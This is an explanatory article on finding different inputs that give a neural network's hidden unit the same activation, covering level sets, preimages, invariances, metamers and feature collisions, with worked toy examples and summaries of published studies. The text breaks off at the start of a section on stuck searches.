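# Finding different inputs that give one hidden unit the same activation, and what they show about the unit

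## What it means for two inputs to be the same to one unit

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made of units. The University of Edinburgh's *Neural networks introduction* defines a unit as a simple computation that produces one output from a set of inputs. Units that come before the network's final output are hidden units, and the number a hidden unit outputs for a given input is its activation.

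Training adjusts a network until its final output is good, but nobody specifies what each hidden unit should compute, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. One way is to search for inputs that look very different but give a unit the same activation. Whatever these inputs share is a clue to what the unit detects, and the differences between them did not affect its activation.

A typical unit computes its activation in two steps. First, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. This sum is the pre-activation. The unit then applies a simple function, the nonlinearity, to the pre-activation to get the activation. A very common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without a nonlinearity between them, multiple layers would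 amount to a single weighted sum.

### A unit with three inputs

Consider a unit with the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the activation

ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1).

Its weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and its bias is −1. Here are three inputs with the same activation:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 4 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| (3, 2, 0) | 6 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
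| (0, 0, 8) | 0 − 0 + 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 |

Suppose a researcher searches for inputs that give the unit an activation of 3, the target value. Each row of the table is then a preimage, an input that gives the unit the target value. The level set is the set of all inputs that give exactly 3. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, picture a unit's activation as the height of a landscape over all possible images, so a level set is something like a contour line on a map. Computer searches seldom hit the target exactly, so the researcher also sets a tolerance, which is how far an activation can be from the target and still count as a match. With a tolerance of 0.1, the input (2.04, 0, 0) counts as a preimage because its activation is 3.08.

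The differences between the rows explain why they match. Going from (2, 0, 0) to (3, 2, 0) changes the input by (1, 2, 0). The rise in x₁ adds 2 to the pre-activation and the rise in x₂ subtracts 2. Going from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 8) changes the input by (−2, 0, 8). The fall in x₁ subtracts 4 and the rise in x₃ adds 4. In general, a change (v₁, v₂, v₃) leaves the pre-activation the same when 2v₁ − v₂ + 0.5v₃ = 0, which means the change is perpendicular to the weights (2, −1, 0.5). Such a change is called an invariance of the unit. This unit's invariances can be scaled up without limit. For example, adding (1, 2, 0) to (2, 0, 0) a thousand times gives (1002, 2000, 0), and the activation is still 3.

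x₂ affects the activation, even though the first two rows have different values of x₂ and the same activation. Changing x₂ alone, from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0), lowers the activation from 3 to 1. The combined change between the two rows leaves the activation the same, but each of the three inputs affects it when changed alone.

### How large a level set is

Any x₁ and x₂ (say 5 and 1) give a preimage of 3 for this unit if x₃ = 8 − 4x₁ + 2x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ are free and the equation fixes x₃, the preimages form a plane in three-dimensional space. More generally, one equation in d unknowns normally leaves a surface of d − 1 dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the images that give one unit a particular activation normally form a surface of 150,527 dimensions.

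Wang and Ponce explain that the count holds when the target is a regular value, meaning that at every input in the level set some small change would raise or lower the activation. At a peak no small change raises the activation, and the count can fail. For example, an idealised unit with two inputs might have the activation 10 − x₁² − x₂². The preimages of 9 form a circle of radius 1, those of 9.99 form a circle of radius 0.1, and the only preimage of 10 is the point (0, 0). So the set of matching inputs shrinks as the target approaches the unit's maximum, and at the maximum it may contain only one input.

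An activation of zero after a ReLU causes the opposite problem, because very different inputs count as the same. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) gives the inverse of the ReLU function, in which a positive output can only come from the same positive number, while an output of zero can come from any number up to and including zero. For the three-input unit, every input with 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ ≤ 1 gives zero, and these inputs fill half of the input space. The inputs (0, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 0) have pre-activations of −1 and −101, yet both have an activation of zero. The shared zero shows only that neither weighted sum was above 1. Finding two inputs that both give zero is therefore easy and shows very little about the unit.

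The flat plane in the example is also a special case, because that unit receives the network's input directly, while a deeper unit receives the outputs of other units. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes how a ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions (convex polytopes) and reduces to one weighted sum plus a constant within each region. The level set of a deeper unit therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at angles.

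For deeper units, an invariance found near one input may not hold near another. Suppose a second-layer unit adds up ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). Its activation is |x₁| + |x₂|, and the inputs that give 3 form a diamond. The change (1, −1) is an invariance along one side of the diamond, where it moves (1, 2) to (2, 1) and the activation stays at 3. On another side, the same change moves (−1, 2) to (0, 1), and the activation drops from 3 to 1.

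### Maximising, matching one unit and matching a layer

Three kinds of search produce images for a unit or a network and are easy to confuse. Here f(x) is a unit's activation on the input x.

Maximising a unit means searching for the input x that makes f(x) as large as possible. The result is called a most exciting input, and the researcher does not choose how high its activation will be.

Matching a unit means first choosing a target c, then searching for inputs with f(x) = c. A 2013 review, *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, treats this as minimizing the discrepancy between f(x) and c, such as the squared error. Repeating the search from different starting points gives different members of the level set.

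An input matches a reference input at a layer if every unit in the layer has the same activation for both. Such an input is a metamer of the reference, and it satisfies one equation per unit. In *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Carlsson (2019) works out the preimage of a ReLU layer's output, which is the set of all inputs that produce that output. Each unit with a positive output confines the input to a flat surface, and each unit with an output of zero confines it to a half-space. The preimage is the overlap of these surfaces and half-spaces. It may be a whole region or a single point, and for some outputs it is empty.

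In the three-input example, adding units quickly narrows the set of matching inputs. If we add a second unit with the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), the three inputs in the table, which all gave 3 on the original unit, give 1, 4 and 7 on the new one. Some inputs, such as (1, −1, 2), still match (2, 0, 0) on both units, but they lie on a line, whereas the inputs that match it on the original unit alone form a plane. A third active unit whose weights are not a linear combination of the other two sets would leave only (2, 0, 0). Metamers are therefore evidence about what a layer as a whole discards, and two inputs can be the same to one unit without being close to metamers.

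Studies that match a single unit's activation also differ in how close the match must be. Wang and Ponce penalised any gap between the activation and an exact target value. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, accepted any activation within a band, for example from 50 to 60. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, looked for varied images with activations near the maximum rather than at a chosen lower level. They required the average activation of a batch to stay above 90% of the maximum, so single images could fall lower.

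The activations a study gets can also differ from the ones it aims for. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tried to match the activation of a reference image while making the new image as different from it as possible. For 77 output units of an image classifier, the resulting images had activations 34% below the reference on average. Tausani and colleagues call this a minor drop, but it is a much looser match than the 10% that Cadena and colleagues allowed. A claim that a unit is invariant to some change doesn't mean much unless it includes how much the activation was allowed to vary.

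### Where the two approaches come from

Neuroscientists looked for different stimuli that give a neuron the same response, using what they call the iso-response method, before similar searches were run on artificial networks. *The iso-response method* (Gollisch and Herz, 2012) traces the approach to measurements of hearing thresholds and early work on the frog's retina. In an ordinary experiment, researchers present stimuli from a fixed list and record how strongly a neuron fires. In an iso-response experiment, they first choose a firing rate, and a computer adjusts the stimulus after each recording until the neuron fires at that rate. The computer then repeats this for other combinations of stimulus components.

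This is worth the trouble because a neuron's output has distortions of its own. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons*, a study of the primary visual cortex, explains the problem with a classic test of whether a neuron simply adds up its inputs, which checks whether the response to two stimuli together equals the sum of the responses to each alone. A firing threshold is enough to make a neuron fail this test. The three-input unit also fails it, since (1, 0, 0) gives 1 and (0, 0, 2) gives 0, but their sum, (1, 0, 2), gives 2. Yet the unit only adds up weighted inputs before its threshold, and its flat level set shows this directly. All inputs in a level set have gone through the same distortion to the same result, so the distortion cannot affect the shape of the set.

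Gollisch and Herz describe how finding sounds that produce equal firing settled a question about hearing in locusts. There were three hypotheses about what drives a receptor cell's firing rate when a sound contains several tones: the maximum amplitude of the eardrum's vibration, the energy of that vibration, or the average size of the pressure wave. Each hypothesis predicts a different curve for the pairs of tone amplitudes that produce equal firing. The experimenters played two pure tones at once and adjusted their amplitudes until the cell fired 175 times per second. The resulting pairs lay on an ellipse, as the energy hypothesis predicts, and the other two curves did not fit. The result is unusually clean, partly because the experimenters had only two numbers to vary and had chosen them in advance. An image has far more numbers to vary, and nobody knows beforehand which combinations of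 them matter.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the search for an input that maximises a unit's value to the study of deep networks in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and called it activation maximisation. They started from random pixels and repeatedly made the small change that would raise the unit's pre-activation fastest, until it stopped rising. After every step they rescaled the pixel values to a fixed norm, because otherwise the search could keep raising the pre-activation just by making those values larger. For a unit in the first layer, the result is a multiple of the unit's weights.

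For deeper units, the researchers ran each search from nine random starting points and were surprised to get mostly the same pattern. This held for handwritten digits and for natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single pattern.

Even where all nine searches agree, they only locate the peak and don't show how the activation falls off around it. This does no harm for a first-layer unit, because the weights determine every level set, but for other units it can leave out most of what matters. For example, the idealised unit from before, 10 − x₁² − x₂², and a second unit, 10 − x₁² − 0.01x₂², both reach their maximum activation of 10 at (0, 0). But among the inputs that give an activation of 9, x₂ ranges from −1 to 1 for the first unit and from −10 to 10 for the second. Maximisation does not reveal that the second unit tolerates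 changes in x₂ that are ten times as large. Cadena and colleagues point out the same problem in real neurons. A complex cell in visual cortex keeps firing when a striped pattern shifts sideways and a simple cell does not, yet maximisation can produce the same single image for both.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) gives evidence that one hidden unit in a network trained on photographs is better described as detecting fur texture than dog heads. The image that activated the unit most looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. But a search that also rewarded images for differing from one another found some without eyes, and one with edges that curved upwards. The photographs that activated the unit broadly supported the fur description, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

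## Why matching inputs need not resemble the training data

Even a successful search for an image that gives a unit a chosen activation often produces something close to noise, or a picture unlike anything in the training set. This happens because of how training works, and because very few of all possible images look like photographs.

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is on the training inputs. A hidden unit's activation affects the loss only through that output, and only on those inputs. On any other input, the activation is a by-product of the trained weights.

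### What training leaves undetermined

Suppose the earlier unit, with activation ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1), was trained only on inputs where x₃ was zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weight on x₃ stayed at its random initial value of 0.5. If it had started at −0.5, the unit would have had the same activation on every training input, and the rest of training would have gone the same way. But (0, 0, 8), which is a preimage of 3 with the original weight, would give 0, and (0, 0, −8) would give 3.

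Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove a general version of this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They consider networks with one hidden layer, in which training changes only the hidden units' weights. If all training inputs lie in a flat subspace, the part of each unit's weights perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting value. Because these weights remain, a small change to the input in one of the perpendicular directions can flip the network's classification when those directions far outnumber the hidden units.

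Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network less sensitive to such changes, but inputs unlike the training data can still give the same activation. Even if the penalty shrank the weight on x₃ to exactly zero, (2, 0, x₃) would give an activation of 3 for any value of x₃.

The theorem applies only loosely to real images, because they don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. The other 2,856 directions account for the remaining 5%, so training does change the weights along them, but only weakly.

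Whole networks have a similar weakness. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits did poorly on inputs further from its training data, such as printed digits, and links such failures to directions the training data do not populate. This result concerns the network's final output, but the network computes that output from its hidden units.

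### How little of a level set looks natural

Photographs of 224 by 224 pixels vary in far fewer ways than their 150,528 numbers allow. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of dimensions along which images vary in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their method uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours, because the number of neighbours grows faster with distance in a set with more dimensions. The estimates ranged from 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they counted. As a check, they generated artificial images by varying only ten numbers, and the method gave an estimate of about 10.

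The exact figure is uncertain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares several methods on 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, with estimates ranging from about 8 to about 85. Estimates also vary between images, and *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) found higher ones for images with more detail and texture. The argument holds despite this uncertainty, because even 85 is far below the 784 pixels of those digit images, and ImageNet's dimension could be ten times the estimate and still be tiny next to its 150,528 input values.

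Suppose the set of photographs has 43 dimensions. Fixing a unit's activation normally removes one dimension, so the photographs that give that activation would form a set of about 42 dimensions. The whole level set has 150,527. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) counts constraints instead, noting that data that vary in d ways but consist of n numbers satisfy n − d constraints. Photographs would then satisfy 150,485 constraints, and matching one unit's activation doesn't enforce any of them.

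Preimages can still be ordinary images. If a training photograph gives the unit an activation of 3, that photograph is a preimage of 3, and some slightly altered versions of it will be too. But a search can't be expected to end near a photograph unless it starts from one or something else keeps it among natural-looking images.

### Why matching photographs are not enough

A researcher could avoid this problem by keeping only the training images whose activations are close enough to the target. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán object that this "may rule out all images". A training set is finite, so it may contain no images in the chosen range even if natural-looking ones exist. The researcher also may not have the training set.

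They also object that a real photograph mixes features that affect the unit with features that don't. If a photograph of a dog on grass gives the right activation, the unit might be responding to the dog, the grass or the lighting, and we can't tell which from the photograph alone.

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore use synthetic images, but accept only members of the level set that have pixel values in the valid range and look natural. The first requirement alone can rule out every preimage. If each input of the three-input unit has to lie between 0 and 1, the pre-activation is at most 2 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so it cannot reach the target of 3.

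### Computing a preimage exactly

For a ReLU network, one can in principle compute every preimage instead of searching for a few. The method in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Each unit in a layer is either on (positive) or off (zero), so a layer of M units has 2ᴹ combinations. Within one combination, each unit that is on equals its pre-activation, and each unit that is off has a pre-activation of at most zero. Solving these linear equations and inequalities gives one flat piece of the preimage, or shows that the combination is impossible.

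The matching inputs for the second-layer unit with activation |x₁| + |x₂| can be worked out by hand. The unit adds up ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), each of which can be on or off, so there are 16 combinations. If only ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) are on, the target of 3 requires x₁ + x₂ = 3 with both numbers positive, which is one side of the diamond. Three more combinations give the other sides, and four give the corners. The remaining eight give no matching inputs, mostly because a number and its negative can't both be positive.

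A single layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰ combinations, and the method's worst-case running time is double exponential.

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) approximate the preimage instead of computing it exactly. Their program, PREMAP2, starts from a limited set of inputs, such as every way of filling a small patch in an otherwise fixed image. It replaces each ReLU that could be on or off with a pair of linear bounds, and uses these to find a flat-sided region that either lies inside the preimage or contains all of it. Then it splits the inputs according to whether one hidden unit is on or off, and repeats the process on each part, where the bounds are usually tighter.

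Unlike the previous version, PREMAP2 can handle convolutional networks, which are common for images. Its target must be a range of outputs, because it measures progress by volume and the set of inputs that produce one exact value normally has no volume. An activation range such as 50 to 60 would fit, but Björklund and colleagues apply the program to final outputs, for example to check whether a classification stays correct whatever fills a patch of the image.

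### A whole layer compared with one unit

Fixing one unit's activation removes only one dimension from the set of possible inputs. Far fewer inputs match every unit in a layer. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, worked out when a ReLU layer's output has only one preimage, when its preimages form a bounded region and when they extend without limit. They use "finite" and "infinite" to describe the volume of the preimages, not the number of inputs. A layer's output can't have exactly two preimages, or any other finite number above one, because every input on the straight line between two preimages is also a preimage.

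A few small units are enough to produce all of these cases. In the earlier example, three active units left (2, 0, 0) as the only match. With just the first two, the three-input unit and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), the matching inputs form the line (2 − t, −t, 2t), which has no ends. Suppose the third unit is instead ReLU(x₃ − 2). It is off at (2, 0, 0) and must stay off for an input to match, so t can't go above 1, and the line now has one end. A fourth unit, ReLU(−x₃ − 2), keeps t from going below −1, which leaves the segment between (3, 1, −2) and (1, −1, 2).

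Behrmann and colleagues then tested a network trained to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. Its hidden layers had 3,500 and 784 units. They chose 3,500 so that roughly 784 units would often be on at once, giving one equation per pixel. They assumed that if a test image turned on 784 or more units, no other input had the same layer output. For images that turned on fewer than 723, the set of inputs with the same layer output was unbounded. Between 723 and 784, some sets were bounded and others unbounded. The bounded sets were of little practical interest because the active units fixed the image so tightly that any remaining change was imperceptible.

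A narrower layer allows much larger changes to the input. In a network with only 100 units in its first layer, Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of a 3 until it looked like a 6, and separately until it looked like a 4, without changing any of the 100 activations. This is less surprising given that the image has 784 dimensions and holding 100 activations fixed leaves at least 684 of them free.

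Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that large ReLU layers with random weights and no biases have a sharp width threshold above which no two inputs match on all units. The threshold is somewhere between 4 and 7 units per input number. Numerical estimates put it near 6.7, which is about a million units for a 224 by 224 color image. Two units per input number are too few with random weights because, although a typical input turns on about half of the units, some inputs turn on far fewer, and one such input is enough to produce a match. Carefully chosen weights need only two units per input number, since subtracting ReLU(−x) from ReLU(x) gives back x.

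Two inputs that match on a whole layer also match on each unit in it. So when very different images match on a layer, the differences between them leave each unit's activation unchanged, and normally many other differences would too.

### Very different images with nearly the same features

Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, searched for such images. They define a feature collision as two inputs having the same activations across a layer. Their search uses the flat part of the ReLU. If a unit is off for the target image, its activation stays at zero however far its pre-activation falls. They keep the positive pre-activations close to their target values, pick one unit that is off and push its pre-activation as low as possible. Repeating this with other units gives several images, and mixtures of those images should nearly collide with the target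 too.

They first tried this on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, using an image of a 7 as the target. One search started from the 7 itself and another from a different image in the dataset. The second search produced images that were clearly not 7s. The researchers then made 2,000 random mixtures from each set of results, and the network classified every one as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0. They got similar results with VGG-16, a much larger network that classifies photographs.

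The images within each set were fairly similar. In the digit experiments, the average distance between them was only 12–13% of the average distance between two images in the dataset, and Li and colleagues concede that a human might not notice the differences. To get more visible differences, they built images out of patches of real photographs. In one case they made an image of a church collide with an image of a cleaver. The network still put all the mixtures in the same class as the cleaver, but they matched it only loosely, with a confidence of 0.80 compared with 0.999 for the cleaver itself.

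Exact collisions don't require a ReLU. In *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022) looked for changes to a layer's input that the layer's weights map to zero. Such a change leaves every pre-activation the same, whatever nonlinearity follows. They counted the independent changes of this kind for the first layer of various image networks. AlexNet had 299, ResNet-50 had 84, ViT-Base (a vision transformer) had 13, and VGG-16 had none. The totals over all layers were in the thousands, but a change to a later layer's input helps a search only if an actual image can produce it.

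### When collisions are hard to find

If a layer has fewer units than inputs and the inputs can take any value, ordinary linear algebra can always find a change to the input that the weights turn into zero. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows only inputs made up of 1s and −1s. Adding such a change to one of these inputs would usually produce numbers other than 1 and −1, so this method no longer works. For example, the three-input unit has eight such inputs, and all eight have different pre-activations. The only positive activations are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and each has just one preimage.

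Benedetti and colleagues study layers with random weights whose units output only 1 or −1. Whether collisions are hard to find depends on the nonlinearity. If the output is constant once the pre-activation passes a modest threshold, and the layer has few units relative to the input dimension, an efficient algorithm can find two substantially different inputs that collide by pushing all the pre-activations of both above the threshold.

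The hard case is a nonlinearity that flips back and forth many times over a wide range of pre-activations, at random points that differ from unit to unit. Here they prove that online algorithms, which build the inputs one number at a time, have only an exponentially small chance of finding collisions between inputs that differ in a substantial fraction of their numbers. They have not ruled out that other kinds of algorithm could find such collisions.

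The year before, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues had used similar mathematics in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025), with the roles of weights and data swapped. They define a collision as two sets of weights that produce the same label for each data point. They conjecture that collisions are hard to find when the nonlinearity flips at regular intervals. Their evidence includes two algorithms that stopped working even earlier than the theory predicted.

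This difficulty comes entirely from having to match many outputs at once. If a single unit can output only 1 or −1, any three input vectors must include two that give the same output. A unit with real-valued activations also has plenty of near-matches, if we allow some tolerance and the unit has more than a handful of inputs. Suppose the unit computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each 1 or −1, with weights between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −100 and 100. If we divide that range into 1,000 bands of width 0.2, the average band contains about 10²⁷ input vectors.

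### Two views of off-data preimages

Researchers disagree about how much inputs that don't resemble the training data can explain about a unit. Some think these inputs reveal the function the unit computes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) argues that searching only the training and test sets is needlessly restrictive, and that optimising an input separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely correlates with it.

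The opposing view comes mainly from work on feature attribution, which divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) states the principle that an explanation of a model's behaviour on real data should not depend on how the model behaves on other inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) applies the same principle to models that behave alike on the data but may differ on other inputs.

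Shapley values, a common attribution method, often involve replacing parts of an input and recording how the output changes, and the altered inputs can be quite unnatural. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. This could distort the explanation for an ordinary picture of a dog. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how researchers deliberately exploited this problem. They took models that relied entirely on sensitive features, such as racial background, and changed the models' behaviour only on inputs unlike the data. The Shapley values for those features were then zero, although the models still relied on them for real inputs.

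For a single unit, both views can be right about the same preimages. Suppose that in every training input of the three-input unit, x₁ equals x₂ and x₃ is zero. The only preimage of 3 that fits this pattern is (4, 4, 0), which can't show whether the unit uses x₁, x₂ or both. The off-data preimages (2, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0) show that it uses both. The second has x₁ higher by 1 and x₂ higher by 2, yet the activation is the same, so the weights on x₁ and x₂ must have opposite signs, and the weight on x₁ must be twice as large in magnitude. As the first view holds, this is a fact about the function.

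But it is also an accident of the random starting weights. Since x₁ and x₂ were always equal in training, every training step changed their weights by the same amount. Training could therefore change the sum of the two weights, which is 1, but not the gap of 3 between them. A unit with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would have had the same activation on every training input, but (2, 0, 0) would give it an activation of 0. The second view is right that the gap has no effect on how the unit handles inputs where x₁ and x₂ are equal.

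The gap matters once the network receives inputs that break the pattern, whether by chance or by an attacker's design. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's requirement that preimages look natural is a compromise between the two views. It excludes noise but still allows images outside the training set. But if x₁ equals x₂ in all natural inputs, the requirement also excludes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 0), so the search can never reveal that the unit responds differently to x₁ and x₂.

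## Setting the target value and finding the first matching input

Before searching, the researcher has to choose a unit, decide which of its numbers to match, and set a target value and a tolerance. A careless choice can make the unit appear to have an invariance it doesn't have.

### One position or a whole channel

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and the resulting activations form a grid called a feature map, or channel. Each position in the grid is one unit. A researcher can match the activation at one position or the average over the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* used whole channels for most of its images.

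Averaging a channel's activations makes the result invariant to shifts, except at the edges, whatever the weights are, because shifting an image only moves the activations along the map. Suppose an image is a row of five pixels, and each unit in a channel takes one pixel, subtracts the pixel to its right, and applies a ReLU. The image (0, 3, 0, 0, 0) gives the four units activations of 0, 3, 0 and 0. Shifting the bright pixel one place to the right gives 0, 0, 3 and 0. The average is 0.75 both times, but the second unit's activation drops from 3 to 0.

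Cadena and colleagues chose single units because they wanted to know whether a unit's activation stays the same when a striped pattern slides sideways, which an image made for a whole channel can't show. They made each image exactly as large as the unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect the unit, so that the feature map had only one position.

An average can also hide differences in how strongly each unit activates. The image (3, 2.25, 1.5, 0.75, 0), a smooth ramp, gives all four units an activation of 0.75. Its average activation is the same as that of the single bright pixel, but every unit's activation differs between the two images.

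### Activation or pre-activation

For a ReLU unit and a positive target, matching the activation gives the same level set as matching the pre-activation. If the target is zero, matching the pre-activation is much stricter, because any pre-activation of zero or below gives an activation of zero.

Other nonlinearities can make the tolerance misleading. The sigmoid function maps every pre-activation to a value between 0 and 1. Pre-activations of 5 and 10 become about 0.993 and 0.99995, so a tolerance of 0.01 on the activation treats them as the same. That is reasonable for studying what the unit passes to the next layer, but not for studying how strongly the input fits the unit's weights.

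### Choosing the target

One way to choose a target is to run real inputs through the network and take a percentile of the unit's activations. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images in primary visual cortex*, used targets from the 20th to the 80th percentile of a neuron's firing rates. The advantage is that real inputs produce activations in this range. But percentiles depend on the dataset, and for a ReLU unit many of them can be zero. If the unit is off for 60% of the inputs, every percentile below the 60th is zero.

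Another way to set the target is to take a fraction of the unit's maximum activation. Wang and Ponce searched at 11 levels, from zero up to the maximum. The target then depends on how the researcher found the maximum. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes a unit whose highest activation on 1,431,167 ImageNet images was 40.55, while a synthetic image reached 72.42. Half of the synthetic maximum is 36.2, which is 89% of the highest ImageNet activation. A target of 80% would be 57.9, far above the activation from any of the ImageNet images.

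The target also affects which invariances a search can find. Cadena and colleagues describe a model of a complex cell whose activation stays above 80% of its maximum at every stripe position but peaks at only one. A target of 95% would exclude many positions, while at 80% all of them can appear if the search can lower the contrast where the activation would otherwise be too high.

### How close counts as a match

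A tolerance of 0.1 is strict for a unit whose activations on real inputs have a standard deviation of 2. If the standard deviation is 0.05 and the target is near the average, most real inputs fall within the same tolerance. Setting the tolerance as a fraction of the standard deviation makes it comparable between units.

The three-input unit from earlier, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1), shows how a fixed tolerance can create an apparent invariance. With a target of 3 and a tolerance of 0.1, an input can lie up to 0.04 from the level set and count as a match. If we divide the weights, bias and target by ten and keep the tolerance at 0.1, the level set is the same plane, but an input can lie up to 0.44 from it. The rescaled unit seems to tolerate changes ten times as large only because its activations are on a smaller scale.

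### The loss and the update

The search needs a number that shrinks as the input gets closer to a match. The usual choice is the squared gap between the activation f(x) and the target c:

L(x) = (f(x) − c)².

The search then changes the input repeatedly according to the rule

x ← x − 2η(f(x) − c)∇f(x).

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which lists how fast the activation changes as each input number increases, and η sets the size of the steps. The input moves in the direction that raises the activation fastest if the activation is too low, and in the opposite direction if it is too high.

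Wang and Ponce used a variant of this loss, the absolute gap |f(x) − c|. Its gradient doesn't shrink near the target, so the search can keep overshooting unless the steps get smaller. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, divided the squared gap by the squared target. For one unit, missing the target by 10% then gives the same loss whether the target is 3 or 300, but the target can't be zero.

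Suppose the search for an input that gives the three-input unit an activation of 3 starts at the origin, (0, 0, 0). The pre-activation there is −1 and the activation is 0. A small change to the input leaves the activation at 0, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves.

Using the pre-activation solves this, because its gradient is always the weights, (2, −1, 0.5). With η = 0.05, each step removes just over half of the remaining gap. Five steps take the pre-activation from −1 to 1.10, 2.10, 2.57, 2.80 and then 2.90, which is within 0.1 of the target. If η is above about 0.19, each step overshoots the target by more than the previous gap, and the search diverges. *MAME* (2025) used a squared loss to move one component of a network's image representation to a set value, and tuned the step size separately for each target.

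For a weighted sum, we can also calculate the exact step that closes the gap, which is called a projection:

x ← x + (c − a(x)) w / ‖w‖².

a(x) is the pre-activation, w is the weight vector, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. From the origin, the gap is 4, so the step is 4/5.25 ≈ 0.76 times the weights, and the search arrives at about (1.52, −0.76, 0.38). From (0, 4, 0), where the pre-activation is −5, the gap is 8 and the search arrives at about (3.05, 2.48, 0.76). Both inputs give the unit an activation of 3.

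### What the starting point leaves behind

The two results differ by (1.52, 3.24, 0.38), entirely because the searches started from different points. Each search moved only along the weights, so the differences between the starting points in directions perpendicular to the weights remained. Differences in those directions have no effect on the unit.

In an image of 150,528 numbers, a single projection changes the image along one direction and leaves the other 150,527 unchanged, so a search that starts from noise can match the target and still end with noise. For the same reason, if all the starting images share a feature, the matching images will probably share it too, even if it has no effect on the unit.

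In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues used a search like this on a deeper unit. They trained a network with three hidden layers on photographs of faces and picked a random unit in the third layer. They found three training images that gave the unit an activation close to 2.5, then moved each image along the unit's local weights until the activation was exactly 2.5. To get the local weights, they multiplied the layers' weight matrices together, leaving out the units that were off for that image.

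These weights hold only within one flat-sided region of the input space, so a long step may leave that region and need correcting. For example, the earlier unit has activation |x₁| + |x₂|. If the target is 1 and the starting point is (0.2, 2), the local weights are (1, 1), and the projection leads to (−0.4, 1.4), where the activation is 1.8. Since x₁ is now negative, the local weights are (−1, 1). A second projection leads to (0, 1), where the activation equals the target.

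Montúfar and colleagues concluded from their three images that the unit responds to a wide-open mouth and open eyes, and is invariant to other features such as eyebrows. The images are good evidence of invariance to eyebrows, because the eyebrows differed while the activation stayed the same. They are weaker evidence that the unit responds to the mouth and eyes, because all three searches started from photographs of faces that already activated the unit to a similar degree, and three faces could easily share a feature that has nothing to do with the unit.

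### When the search gets stuck

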